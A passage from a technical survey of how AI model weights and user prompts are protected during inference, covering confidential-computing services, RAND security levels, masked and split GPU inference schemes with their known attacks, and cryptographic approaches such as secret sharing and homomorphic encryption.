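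Cloud companies sometimes promise confidentiality by contract. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own operators have no access to customers' data, and it guarantees this in its service terms. Outsiders would find such controls hard to check, although a third party has reviewed Amazon's. Unlike that review, which covers the design as it stood at the time, attestation gives fresh evidence about a particular machine.

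### Cohere: hiding prompts from the company that made the model

Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere launched the encrypted version of Model Vault on 16 September 2026. Kerner also cites press reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models earlier that month, after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. Those customers were worried about the model company itself, so a service that hides prompts only from the cloud provider would not have reassured them.

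Cohere gives each Model Vault customer a dedicated deployment, which rules out cache-timing attacks between customers. It charges the same for the encrypted version as for the standard one, at least at launch.

Cohere's *Security Model* names four parties that could read a prompt in an ordinary hosted service: the infrastructure provider, the operator of the serving software, the model's supplier and the company that runs the service. Cohere claims that none of them can read prompts in its attested service. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine with an attested NVIDIA GPU, and requests stay encrypted until they reach it.

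Cohere also lists what a customer still has to trust:

- the processor and GPU, with their firmware;
- Intel's attestation service;
- the process that builds the virtual machine's image;
- the containers that run inside it, and the policy that controls them;
- the customer's own computers.

On Intel machines, Intel both supplies the processor and determines whether it is genuine. Cohere mentions an optional service for verifying the attestation service, but Intel runs that too.

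Cohere says that customers don't need to trust either it or the cloud company. That is true only if outsiders can inspect the software that handles the prompts. Cohere's documentation describes the containers and their policy as open source, but Kerner reports that Cohere was still planning to open the full serving stack at launch. The two statements may refer to different parts of the system. Until outsiders can read all of it, customers have to take Cohere's word that no component logs their prompts. Customers also can't audit some firmware and virtual devices from the hardware and cloud vendors, because they are closed source.

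It is also unclear how often the attestation is checked. Manoj Govindassamy, who directs model serving at Cohere, told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner could not establish whether verification happens once at start-up or on each request. The frequency is probably somewhere in between, because Cohere's proxy checks the evidence when it fetches an encryption key.

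Cohere is fairly open about the remaining risks. It lists side channels, physical attacks, interruption of the service, and traffic patterns, including the size and timing of messages and which model the customer calls. Its examples of physical attack are power analysis, electromagnetic analysis and invasive chip probing. These sound like work for a specialised laboratory, but the memory-bus attacks of 2025 were cheap, so a customer could easily underestimate the risk.

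Cohere makes no promises about its weights in this document, and its threat model covers only prompts and responses. The weights are in the same protected memory as the prompts while the model runs, so the cloud company presumably cannot read them there. But a model's owner would also want to know who holds the key to the stored copy of the weights.

### NVIDIA: a proprietary model on somebody else's machines

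NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* addresses the opposite problem, in which a model owner sends encrypted weights to machines that another organisation runs. NVIDIA has one version for containers under Kubernetes, software that distributes containers over a cluster of servers, and a second version for whole virtual machines. Both divide the work among seven parties:

| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
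|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, serving software, conditions for releasing the key | Defining the approved software and protecting the model | The customer's servers, data stores and logs |
| Data owner | Approved users, rules on data and its retention | Deciding what data may enter and what the service may log | Readable weights, model keys, model internals |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Attestation, measurement and GPU set-up | Correct protection, patches and enforcement of key release | Containers: weights, users' data and administration, unless a contract allows it. Virtual machines: model keys, unless it runs the key service |
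| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, network, storage, monitoring | Keeping the service available and starting it correctly | Readable weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Application developer | Gateway, handling of prompts, user permissions | The application's behaviour under the data owner's rules | Readable weights, model keys |
| Key-release authority | Expected measurements, release policy, key store | Enforcing and auditing the policy | Administration of the servers |
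| End user | Prompts and files | Sending permitted inputs | Model internals, administration |

In a customer's own data centre, the customer may be the data owner, platform operator, application developer and end user at once. Holding all four roles does no harm by itself, because none of them gives access to the weights. But the customer must not also run the key-release authority, because it could then release the key to itself.

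NVIDIA claims that staff with privileged access to the cluster, servers, storage or network should not be able to see the weights, the keys or the decrypted memory "through normal platform control". That covers an administrator who uses the usual tools to inspect a running program or copies files from a disk. Both versions of the document exclude the following:

- a malicious software image from the model provider;
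- flaws in the inference code inside the TEE;
- an application that logs prompts or answers;
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release;
- side channels;
- physical attack;
- denial of service.

A malicious image and a careless log mainly endanger the customer's data. NVIDIA says the parties can agree on signed software, measurements, permitted network connections, logging rules and a key-release policy instead of giving each other unrestricted access to their source code. It reserves source review, outside audits and reproducible builds for deployments that need high assurance, such as those where code handles regulated data. This is looser than Pattern Labs and Anthropic's advice on audits. NVIDIA's approach is easier to justify in a customer's data centre than in a cloud, because the customer runs the network there and can block outgoing connections from a program whose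 code it has not read.

Flaws in the inference code endanger the model owner more here than at an ordinary endpoint. The customer's staff write the prompts, so they can send the server malformed input as often as they like, and they also control the machine it runs on. A successful attack would run inside the TEE, where the weights are readable.

The exclusion for a compromised key administrator is also serious. Experts told RAND that even well-defended organisations may give certain people emergency access to every encryption key for administrative or legal reasons. This access particularly concerned RAND because it bypasses many other defences, and some of the departments that hold it know little about security.

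When the customer houses the server, physical attack is the most troublesome of the attacks that NVIDIA's design doesn't cover. The design can stop a customer that uses only software attacks, or a dishonest administrator who has no access to the server room. A model owner who suspects the customer's management needs other protection.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Demand for such arrangements seems to be growing. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that customers are asking AI laboratories to let them run frontier models on infrastructure the customers control, including clouds within one country's jurisdiction. Pogorelec does not name a laboratory that has agreed or describe the protection any such offer includes. Once the weights leave the laboratory's data centre, a contract alone gives the laboratory no technical means of enforcing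 its terms.

OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard, in September 2026. The release includes a specification for developers to try out, a Python software kit and 91 public tests. The model's builder signs the conditions that a machine must meet, and the weights stay encrypted until the machine proves that it meets them. If the conditions change, the builder can withdraw access.

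The exchange follows the same steps as the key release in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. A key broker issues a single-use challenge, checks the attestation evidence and encrypts the data key to the attested program. The standard's likely benefit is therefore that model builders and customers could use one format across several clouds, instead of each pair having to design its own.

Some of the protection depends on the conditions the builder chooses. The standard calls for GPU attestation only "where required". A builder who forgets to require it could release the weights to a machine with an unprotected GPU, unless the approved software itself checks the GPU.

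A broker can withdraw access by refusing the next request for a key, but a server that already has the weights in memory will keep running unless its software regularly requests permission to continue and stops when the broker refuses.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds help tie the program to its source, but a flaw in the source would appear in both. The description of the hardware runs does not make clear whether OPAQUE ever checked a processor and a GPU together for one launch, which is the case that matters for a large model.

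The code that the public can run is much more limited. The demonstration puts the broker and the supposedly protected program into one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests are split into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They all use artificial root certificates in place of the manufacturers' and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence, so a developer's broker that accepted forged GPU signatures could still pass every test.

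A pass therefore helps find mistakes in the logic of the exchange, such as a broker that accepts an old challenge. A builder who wants to know whether the weights are safe on a particular kind of server has to test the standard on that server, with real evidence.

In Siddique's summary, the standard "protects the model from the customer". Pogorelec points out that it cannot detect a signature made with a stolen attestation key, which is its main weakness. OPAQUE acknowledges the problem and cites the published research on physical attacks. The weakness is greatest against customers who host the server in their own building, and these are the customers the standard is meant to guard against.

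### RAND's security levels for weights

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says RAND identified 38 attack methods and estimated which kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to states, could carry out each one.

SL1 is close to ordinary cloud practice. It includes 128-bit encryption of the weights in storage and on untrusted networks, guarded data centres, access for relevant staff only, and a log of who used the weights and when. These measures leave the weights readable while the model runs.

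SL4 and SL5 are for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels "when available", and sets three conditions for it. None of the three offerings described above meets all of them on its maker's account:

| RAND's condition | Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | NVIDIA's design | Weight Custody Manifest |
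|---|---|---|---|
| The TEE includes protection against physical attack | Physical attack remains a risk | Excluded | OPAQUE does not claim to solve the problem |
| The key to the weights is generated and stored in the TEE | Promised for keys to users' messages, with no claim about weights | The key-release authority holds the key | The key broker holds the key |
| The code is fixed in advance, audited and signed | Measured, and open to audit according to Cohere | Signed and measured, with a source audit only where the parties want one | Measured, with the choice of software left to the builder |

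Cohere's service falls short of a standard for protecting weights, but the company designed it to protect users' prompts. Physical protection is the hardest condition for the other two to meet, because they run on processors and GPUs whose makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

The condition on keys suits a laboratory that keeps its model on its own machines. If the laboratory sends copies to customers, every customer's TEE needs the key to weights encrypted elsewhere, so the key has to be sent to each one. A broker that runs in its own TEE, as Confidential AI's does, is probably the closest equivalent. For dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest going further by isolating the weights from the beginning of training, so that even the owner's staff never have direct access to them.

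RAND's levels also fit a curious host imperfectly. They are organised by the attacker's capability, so a customer with a small security team would rank low. But that customer has the server in its building and could afford a memory-bus attack on it. An owner who chose a security level only by the customer's technical resources could leave out physical protection, even though an attacker with physical access needs few of those resources.

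RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) later expanded the middle level into 262 detailed controls, adapted from a US government catalogue, for defending against organised cybercrime and insiders. They address 31 kinds of attack, and RAND thinks an organisation can introduce them within six to 12 months. The controls against insiders should help against a rogue administrator at the host, but they are less useful if the host's management wants the weights, because management is responsible for applying the controls.

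Work on the highest level, SL5, is at an earlier stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is a first version of a standard for AI data centres. It defines SL5 as security that could "plausibly thwart" priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, a cautious claim for the top of the scale. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to reach that level in the United States. Nevo now also warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources.

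The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a related effort with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip suppliers. The chip suppliers may matter most for models on customers' premises, because a laboratory cannot guard the customer's building and only a chip maker can change how a processor encrypts its memory.

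## Can an untrusted GPU do most of the work on split or masked weights?

The endpoints described so far keep the whole model inside protected hardware, which for a large model means GPUs with a confidential mode. Many machines have only ordinary GPUs, and a protected CPU is much slower. In tests for *SpliTEE*, a GPU produced answers of up to 800 tokens 10 to 27 times as fast as a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. Several research groups have therefore tried to divide the work so that a small trusted part, usually a TEE on the CPU, keeps whatever is secret, while a GPU whose memory the host can read does most of the multiplication.

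### Masking the input

Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh published in 2019, was one of the earliest systems of this kind. It hides the input to a neural network. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W:

1. In advance, the TEE draws a random mask r and computes Wr.
2. When the input arrives, the TEE sends x + r to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns W(x + r), which equals Wx + Wr.
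4. The TEE subtracts Wr, which leaves Wx.

If W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]], x = (1, 2) and r = (4, 5), the GPU receives x + r = (5, 7) and returns W(x + r) = (17, 21). The TEE subtracts Wr = (13, 15) and gets Wx = (4, 6).

With ordinary numbers, the masked input would still reveal something, because a very large sum suggests a large input. Slalom therefore rounds all values to whole numbers and keeps only their remainders after division by a large prime. If r is equally likely to be any remainder, so is x + r, whatever x is. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. *SpliTEE* cites losses of up to 0.5 per cent in Slalom's own tests and up to 1.9 per cent in TwinShield, a later system that applies the same masking to language models.

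Removing the mask gives the correct result only because matrix multiplication is linear. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, is nonlinear, so the same subtraction fails. If the input is −3 and the mask is 5, ReLU of the sum is 2, and subtracting ReLU(5) leaves −3 instead of the correct 0. The TEE has to do such steps itself, so data passes between the TEE and the GPU several times in every layer.

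The TEE also has to compute Wr, which takes a multiplication as large as the one it hands to the GPU. It must repeat this for every input, because each mask can be used for only one. Computing Wr in advance shortens the wait for an answer but doesn't reduce the TEE's total work, and a busy endpoint has little idle time to do it.

The main problem for a model owner is that the GPU must hold W to compute with it, so a host that reads the GPU's memory gets the weights, however well the TEE masks the inputs. Slalom's masking therefore suits a host that owns the model or runs a public one.

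### Splitting the weights

Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, present a protocol that is meant to hide the weights too. It provides the definitions and proofs for SLIP, a system from Microsoft. The owner splits each weight matrix into a sum,

W = T + U,

where the trusted party keeps T and the host gets U. The trusted party can be a secure server that belongs to the model owner, in which case the host's machine doesn't need a TEE at all.

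SLIP chooses T by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of size. The trusted party keeps the k largest pieces as T, and the host gets the rest. Each piece takes little memory to store and little computation to apply. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and k = 40, applying T takes about 330,000 multiplications, or 2 per cent of the 16.8 million for the whole matrix.

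Splitting alone would not protect T. If the trusted party sent unmasked inputs, the host would see each layer's input and, one step later, its output. Suppose the host learns that the example matrix W turns (1, 0) into (2, 0), which is W's first column. It then sees (1, 2) become (4, 6). Subtracting (2, 0) and halving the result gives the second column, (1, 3). A matrix with 4,096 columns needs 4,096 independent inputs, and since every token supplies one, a single long document might be enough. The step after the multiplication can make this harder, but Jain, Lokam and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the host can undo that step.

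The protocol therefore combines the split with masks. For each layer of each inference, the trusted party draws a fresh mask r and computes Ur in advance. It sends x + r, the host returns U(x + r), and the trusted party subtracts Ur, adds Tx and applies the non-linear step. With T = [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and U = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the host receives (5, 7) and returns (12, 7). Subtracting Ur = (9, 5) leaves (3, 2), and adding Tx = (1, 4) gives (4, 6) again.

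### What the theorem promises

The main theorem is that an honest-but-curious host learns nothing from running the protocol beyond the model's input, its output and U. The proof uses the simulation test from secure computation. The simulator gets those three things and fills in uniformly random numbers where the host would see masked inputs. Since masked inputs are themselves uniformly random, nobody can tell the simulation from a real run, even with unlimited computing power. The proof covers a simple network of alternating matrix multiplications and non-linear steps, but Jain, Lokam and colleagues say the protocol also works for other layers of that form.

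The host receives the prompt and the answer by design, so the protocol does not protect users' data from the host. That is acceptable in a customer's own data centre, where the host already has the data.

The theorem also doesn't cover what U reveals, which Jain, Lokam and colleagues address in a separate definition. They measure a copy by its average error, or risk, and call it an ε-approximation if its risk is at most 1 + ε times the original's. A split is *safe* if anyone who can build such a copy from U and questions to the model could build one about as good from the questions alone.

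The protocol assumes a safe split but does not provide one. The paper calls singular value decomposition a "principled and effective heuristic" and leaves the experiments to a companion paper. Filling U with random numbers and setting T = W − U gives a perfectly safe split, but T is then as large and irregular as W, so the trusted party saves no computation. Keeping only the largest components of the decomposition in T makes it small but leaves the rest of W in U.

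A thief could try to replace the missing pieces by training. T has the same form as a LoRA adapter, which ordinary fine-tuning software can train with little compute. The theorem does not cover whether the result would come close to the original, so that would have to be tested by experiment.

The split looks much better for a private adapter on a public model. The host can hold the public weights as U and learn nothing new from them, while the trusted party keeps the adapter as T. The safety assumption then holds almost automatically, although the masks still have to be fresh.

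### If the host returns wrong results

A second version of the protocol adds a check for a host that deviates from it. The trusted party draws a secret random vector z in advance and computes v = zU. When the host returns y for the masked input s, the trusted party compares z·y with v·s, which are equal if y is correct. In the example, z = (2, 3) gives v = (2, 5). The masked input was (5, 7), so v·s = 10 + 35 = 45. The correct answer (12, 7) gives z·y = 24 + 21 = 45. If the host returns (13, 7), z·y is 47 and the trusted party stops.

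A false answer can pass by luck. With arithmetic modulo a prime p, k secret vectors and L layers, the probability that the trusted party accepts a wrong final output is at most

L / pᵏ.

For p = 2³¹ − 1, 32 layers and one vector, that is about one in 67 million. A second vector reduces it to about one in 10¹⁷. The check takes little compute during the request because it replaces a full matrix multiplication with two short ones. It protects the correctness of the answers, while the masks protect T in both versions.

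The protocol's speed is harder to defend. *SLIP-SEC* counts a protocol as efficient if the trusted party does at most about a tenth of the work of running the whole model. But computing Ur for each new mask means multiplying by the whole of U, so the protocol can meet that target only if this preparation is left out of the count. A typical language model also needs about four exchanges per layer, or 128 per token for 32 layers. If the trusted party is a remote server and each exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the exchanges alone take nearly 1.3 seconds per token. A TEE in the same machine avoids that delay, but then the owner depends on attestation again.

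### Shielding selected parts

Other designs leave the matrices whole and protect only some of them. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) sorts the parts of a model by how much they would help an attacker copy the model and how much computing they need. It puts the sensitive parts in an Intel SGX enclave (a small TEE for a single program) and the rest on the GPU.

It is unclear what the GPU actually does. The paper's abstract describes non-linear layers and some sensitive matrices inside the enclave, with the remaining matrix multiplications encrypted and sent to the GPU. But its table of components puts the attention matrices, the feed-forward matrices and the LoRA adapters in the enclave. The GPU gets the embedding table, the activation functions and simple additions. On that account the enclave does nearly all the heavy arithmetic, which is the opposite of Slalom's approach and hard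 to reconcile with the speeds that Nayan and colleagues report:

| | GPU only | SecureInfer | TEE only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 17.40 | 8.44 | 1.81 |
| Wait for the first token | 57 ms | 123 ms | 564 ms |

SecureInfer was 4.7 times as fast as the TEE and about half as fast as the GPU. These figures come from a LLaMA-2 model cut down to four layers and run on a desktop computer. The GPU reached only 17 tokens per second on this small model, probably because the software was slow, so SecureInfer would be further behind a well-tuned GPU server.

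The security test does not cover a curious host that reads the GPU's memory either, because the paper's attacker has ordinary user access to the device. Nayan and colleagues queried the model 1,000 times and trained a smaller one on the answers. The copy matched 83 per cent of the original's tokens without protection and 56 per cent with SecureInfer. SecureInfer also slightly randomises the model's outputs, which presumably caused the drop, since an attacker who sees only answers cannot tell where the matrices are.

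Partial shielding has a poor record against such attackers. In earlier attacks, they inferred the shielded components by comparing the exposed parts with the public model that the owner had fine-tuned to make the protected one.

### What happens when masks repeat

A mask hides an input perfectly only once. If the host sees x + r and later y + r, it can subtract the first from the second and get y − x without knowing r. For example, if x = (1, 2), y = (3, 1) and r = (4, 5), the host sees (5, 7) and (7, 6), and subtracting gives y − x = (2, −1).

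*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that the time needed to prepare fresh masks leads designers to make a version of this mistake. In the 8-billion-weight LLaMA-3, computing the effect of one new mask takes a CPU more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token. A common shortcut is to prepare a small set of K masks and their effects at start-up. For each request, the TEE combines the masks in new random proportions and combines their effects in the same proportions. With K = 10, this takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer.

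Every mask is now different, but all of them are combinations of the same ten base masks. Suppose K = 1 and every mask is a multiple of (1, 2). The host can multiply the first number it sees by 2 and subtract the second, which turns any multiple of (1, 2) into zero. An input of (3, 1) then gives 5, whatever the mask. With ten base masks and thousands of dimensions, a similar filter removes the mask and leaves nearly all of the input.

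Saini and colleagues turned this into an attack on TransLinkGuard, a system that shuffles a model's weights in a secret order. The shuffled model is useless by itself, because only the TEE knows how to arrange the data to match. For one matrix in each layer, the TEE masks the data, shuffles it and sends it to the GPU. The attack has two stages:

1. The host gives the TEE an input of zeros slightly more than K times. The TEE returns pure noise, from which the host builds its filter.
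2. The host gives the TEE inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. After filtering, each result shows where the TEE moved that position. Repeating this for all positions reveals the secret order.

The host can then unshuffle the matrix and go on to the next layer. These are the times for recovering one layer's secret order with K = 10:

| Model | Queries | Time for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
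| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At that rate, the 32 layers of the smallest model would take at least 3.3 hours with the single-threaded program that Saini and colleagues used. The rebuilt model scored 82.34 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second without the TEE, compared with 18 for the protected version.

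This result has two limits. Saini and colleagues attacked a simulation, and they only infer that TransLinkGuard would need the small set of masks to run large models at a useful speed. The attack also requires the host to choose what the TEE masks, so it is evidence about a deviating host, not an honest-but-curious one.

A related attack defeats the integrity checks in Soter, and Saini and colleagues say that TSQP uses the same mechanism. These systems mix test inputs, whose answers are known, into the real data to catch a GPU that returns false results. The tests are combinations of ten fixed inputs, so the host can learn to recognise them by watching the traffic, then answer them correctly and falsify everything else. The check in SLIP-SEC avoids this weakness because its secret vectors never leave the trusted party.

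Saini and colleagues list SLIP among the systems that use masks, but they did not attack it. SLIP's protocol requires a fresh mask every time, and the theorem holds only under that condition. If an engineer reused masks to shorten the preparation, the proof would no longer apply, and the model's answers would not reveal the change.

### What the repairs cost

Simple changes to the mixing don't prevent the attack. If the TEE uses a random subset of the prepared masks each time, the host needs more samples but still succeeds. Increasing K lengthens the attack only in proportion, and the TEE's memory limits K. With 128 MB, a TEE could hold at most about 56 masks per layer for the 8-billion-weight model. Refusing suspicious inputs, such as repeated zeros, would slow an attacker down but not remove the flaw.

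The direct repair is to compute every mask's effect afresh. Saini and colleagues measured this in an SGX enclave:

| LLaMA-3 8B in the TEE | Reused set of masks | Fresh masks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, 128-token prompt | 3.61 seconds | 187 seconds |
| Tokens per second, eight requests at once | 18.6 | 0.5 |

They used a single-threaded program, so a modern confidential virtual machine with many cores should be faster. But a CPU fast enough to prepare all the masks would also be fast enough to do the multiplications itself, so the GPU would add little.

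Alternatively, a trusted server elsewhere could prepare masks and send each one to the TEE for a single use. This keeps the answers fast but makes the endpoint depend on a network connection. With one masked matrix per layer in the 8-billion-weight model, a mask and its effect contain 18,432 four-byte numbers per layer, or about 2.4 MB per token over 32 layers. The trusted server also has to do as much multiplication for that matrix as the host's GPU, so this would not save any computing. An owner might still accept it if a customer's data cannot leave the building.

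Saini and colleagues leave a protocol that is both fast and free of reused secrets as an open problem.

### When the host owns the weights

The case for masking is stronger when it only has to hide the prompt. Talaria and SpliTEE both address a provider that runs its own model and is curious about its users. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* describes Talaria, in which a confidential virtual machine controlled by the user keeps the KV cache and does everything that needs no weights, such as normalisation, attention scores and the choice of the next token. The provider's GPU multiplies masked data by the weights.

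Unlike Slalom, Talaria has to hide the provider's weights from the user, so the user's virtual machine cannot compute a mask's effect itself. Talaria therefore sends the GPU m base masks once, and the GPU returns their effects. For each token, the virtual machine combines the base masks in secret proportions and combines their effects in the same proportions. Because m is smaller than d, the number of dimensions in the data, infinitely many weight matrices would fit what the user knows.

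In the tests, an attacker who saw unmasked data from the first attention layer of Qwen3-8B recovered an average of about 97.6 per cent of the prompt's tokens. With Talaria, the figure fell to 1.34 per cent for prompts and 1.25 per cent for answers. With Cape, an existing method that replaces words in the prompt, the attacker recovered about 85 per cent. Two other attacks also failed against Talaria, which did not change the model's answers.

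These results may overstate the protection, because the base masks are public. This is the same weakness as reusing a set of masks, except that the provider doesn't have to discover the set. According to the paper's appendix, masks must not stay within a publicly known set of directions, since an attacker could then filter them out, but the design seems to keep them within such a set. The paper doesn't describe any of the three tested attacks as using such a filter.

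Choosing a larger m would not solve the problem, because the provider can see the data clearly in the same d − m dimensions where the user does not know the weights. With d = 4,096 and m = 4,000, the provider can filter out the mask in 96 dimensions. In the first layer, where the data depends only on the token, it could probably identify the token by comparing those 96 numbers with its embedding table. Setting m = d would stop the provider from filtering out the mask but let the user work out the weights.

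The paper reports Talaria's speed only in graphs. With up to 32 users, Talaria responded faster than SPD, which hides the real prompt among invented ones, and faster than a system that gives each user a separate protected copy of the model. The second system is a weak baseline because running a copy for each user takes a lot of computing resources. The paper does not compare Talaria with a single confidential GPU server shared by many users.

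### Noise instead of a perfect mask

*SpliTEE* avoids both Slalom's rounding and Talaria's public masks. The provider gives the TEE the weights, so the TEE can prepare each mask's effect itself, as in Slalom. The masks are random noise added to ordinary decimal numbers. The design follows differential privacy, a standard that limits how much anyone can learn about a single item, here one token of the prompt, from noisy data that includes it.

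The noise has to be large enough to cover the difference that changing a token could make. If Δ is the largest possible difference, the standard deviation of the noise is

Δ / ε,

where a smaller ε means more noise and better privacy. The guarantee weakens as the prompt grows, because masking n tokens at level ε gives only √n × ε for the whole prompt. At ε = 0.1, a prompt of 100 tokens has a combined level of 1. A large part of the paper works out Δ for the different steps of a language model.

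Too much noise makes the answer inaccurate, because computers store decimal numbers with limited precision. A machine that keeps seven digits would store 1.2345 + 1,000,000 as 1,000,001, and subtracting the million would leave 1 instead of 1.2345. SpliTEE therefore sets ε so that the rounding error is too small to affect the answers. It also keeps one of the model's large multiplications inside the TEE because of how the noise and errors behave in that step.

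The designers tested SpliTEE with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on Intel TDX and an ordinary GPU. An attacker's model reconstructed prompts from unmasked data with almost 80 per cent accuracy. With the noise, even a model trained on noisy examples recovered no more than the common words that any two unrelated prompts share. This is good evidence that the noise defeats one method of reconstruction. The mathematical guarantee covers all methods, but its strength for a long prompt depends on ε.

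SpliTEE was nearly twice as fast as running the whole model under TDX, and up to 43 per cent faster than a version of Slalom adapted to language models. Since the unprotected GPU was at least 10 times as fast as TDX, it was probably still at least five times as fast as the split system. Confidential mode on a Blackwell GPU usually slows inference far less, so an operator that can get one would need a strong reason to split the model instead.

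## Can cryptography protect the weights without trusted hardware?

The designs in the previous section still need a trusted part, either a TEE on the host's machine or the model owner's server. Two cryptographic tools could remove this need. Secret sharing splits each weight among several hosts so that none can read it alone. Homomorphic encryption lets a single host compute on encrypted weights. Both have security proofs, but they currently make large language models far too slow for ordinary use.

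### Dividing each weight between hosts

Suppose a weight is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The owner picks 3 at random as host A's share and gives host B the share 4, because 3 + 4 = 7. Each host's share was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, so neither host learns anything about the weight from its own share.

If the input is public, each host can work alone. For an input of 2, host A computes 3 × 2 = 6 and host B computes 4 × 2 = 8. The results add up to 14, which is 3 modulo 11, the same as 7 × 2 modulo 11.

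If the user wants to hide the input as well, the user splits it in the same way. The hosts then have to multiply two numbers that neither of them knows. A common method uses a Beaver triple, which consists of random numbers a and b and their product c. The hosts hold all three only as shares. To multiply a weight w by an input x, they reveal to each other the differences d = w − a and e = x − b, and then compute shares of

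wx = c + db + ea + de.

With w = 7, x = 2, a = 5 and b = 9, c is 45, or 1 modulo 11. The hosts see only d = 2 and e = 4. The result is 1 + 18 + 20 + 8 = 47, which is again 3 modulo 11. Like the masks in the previous section, a triple is safe to use only once.

This exchange makes secret sharing slow. According to *LRD-MPC* (2026), the servers perform two to three times as many multiplications as in ordinary inference, and each multiplication takes a round of communication. One round between Southern California and Seattle took almost 35 milliseconds, so a protocol with 1,000 rounds would spend almost 35 seconds on communication alone.

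In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems for running transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on hidden data. They explain that non-linear steps such as softmax, which take little time in ordinary inference, each need several rounds of communication and together account for most of the communication in these systems.

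### Computing on encrypted numbers

A toy version of homomorphic encryption works with digits and a secret key of 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the key's holder adds a random multiple of 10, called noise, and a random multiple of 1,001:

- 3 becomes 3 + 20 + 5 × 1,001 = 5,028.
- 2 becomes 2 + 10 + 7 × 1,001 = 7,019.

To decrypt, the key holder divides by 1,001 and takes the last digit of the remainder. A server without the key can add the two ciphertexts and get 12,047. Dividing that by 1,001 leaves 35, which ends in 5, the sum of 3 and 2. The server can also multiply the ciphertexts and get 35,291,532. The remainder is then 276, which ends in 6, the product of 3 and 2.

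Numbers this small offer no security, but real schemes have the same difficulty with noise. The remainders were 23 and 12 at the start and 276 after one multiplication. If the server multiplies by 5,028 again, the answer should be 18, so the result should decrypt to 8. But the noise is now larger than the key, and the result decrypts to 2.

Larger systems therefore have to refresh their ciphertexts, an operation called bootstrapping that takes up much of the running time. The server is also limited to addition and multiplication, so designers replace functions such as softmax with polynomial approximations.

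### Whose secret does private inference protect?

Of the 62 systems in the review by Das and colleagues, 49 protect both the input and the model. Protecting the model here means hiding its weights from the client rather than from the server, which usually belongs to the model owner.

That suits a laboratory whose customers do not trust it. It may also suit a customer that refuses to send out unencrypted patient records. The customer could send encrypted records to the laboratory's own servers, and no outside host would hold the weights. But this does not help an owner that wants to rent somebody else's machines, because those machines would need the weights.

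In *Gecko*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system for classifying images and sounds, with a chest X-ray service as an example. The user runs a public image network on their own computer, encrypts the resulting features and sends them to the server. The server applies its private predictor, a small network trained for the diagnosis, without decrypting the features. Only the user can decrypt the result.

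Gecko hides the input and the answer from the server and the predictor's weights from the user, but the machine that runs the predictor can see all of it. Inference took 0.4 to 2.2 seconds and used at most 10.8 MB of traffic. Earlier systems that encrypted the whole network took about a minute for one image. Most of the speedup comes from leaving the public network unencrypted, so an owner whose whole model is secret could not expect the same gain.

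### Hiding the weights from the host too

With secret sharing, the owner can split every weight into two shares and give one to each of two hosts. Neither host can learn the weights from its own share, however long it keeps it. But if the hosts exchange shares, they can recover the weights by adding the shares together, and neither the owner nor the users would notice.

If each host has a 2 per cent chance of being willing to steal the weights, and the two chances are independent, there is only a 0.04 per cent chance that both are willing. This is an advantage over attested hosts, where one successful thief is enough. Independence is doubtful, though, because both hosts may receive orders from the same government or run the same faulty software.

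The owner could keep one of the two shares on its own server, so that the host could never assemble the weights without the owner's help. But the owner's server would have to take part in every request and do about as much work as the host's, which removes most of the reason for renting machines.

Homomorphic encryption needs only one host, but someone must hold the decryption key. If the model owner holds it, the user's prompt must be encrypted under the owner's key, and the owner can read any prompt it intercepts. If the user holds it, a user who obtains the encrypted weights from the host can decrypt them.

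Multikey encryption divides this power. Sperling and Kulkarni, in *SONNI*, describe an earlier protocol with a client, a model provider and an outside server:

1. The client encrypts its data with its own key, and the provider encrypts the weights with another.
2. The server, which has neither key, computes the answer. Reading the answer now requires both keys.
3. The provider partly decrypts the answer, and the client combines this with its own partial decryption to read it.

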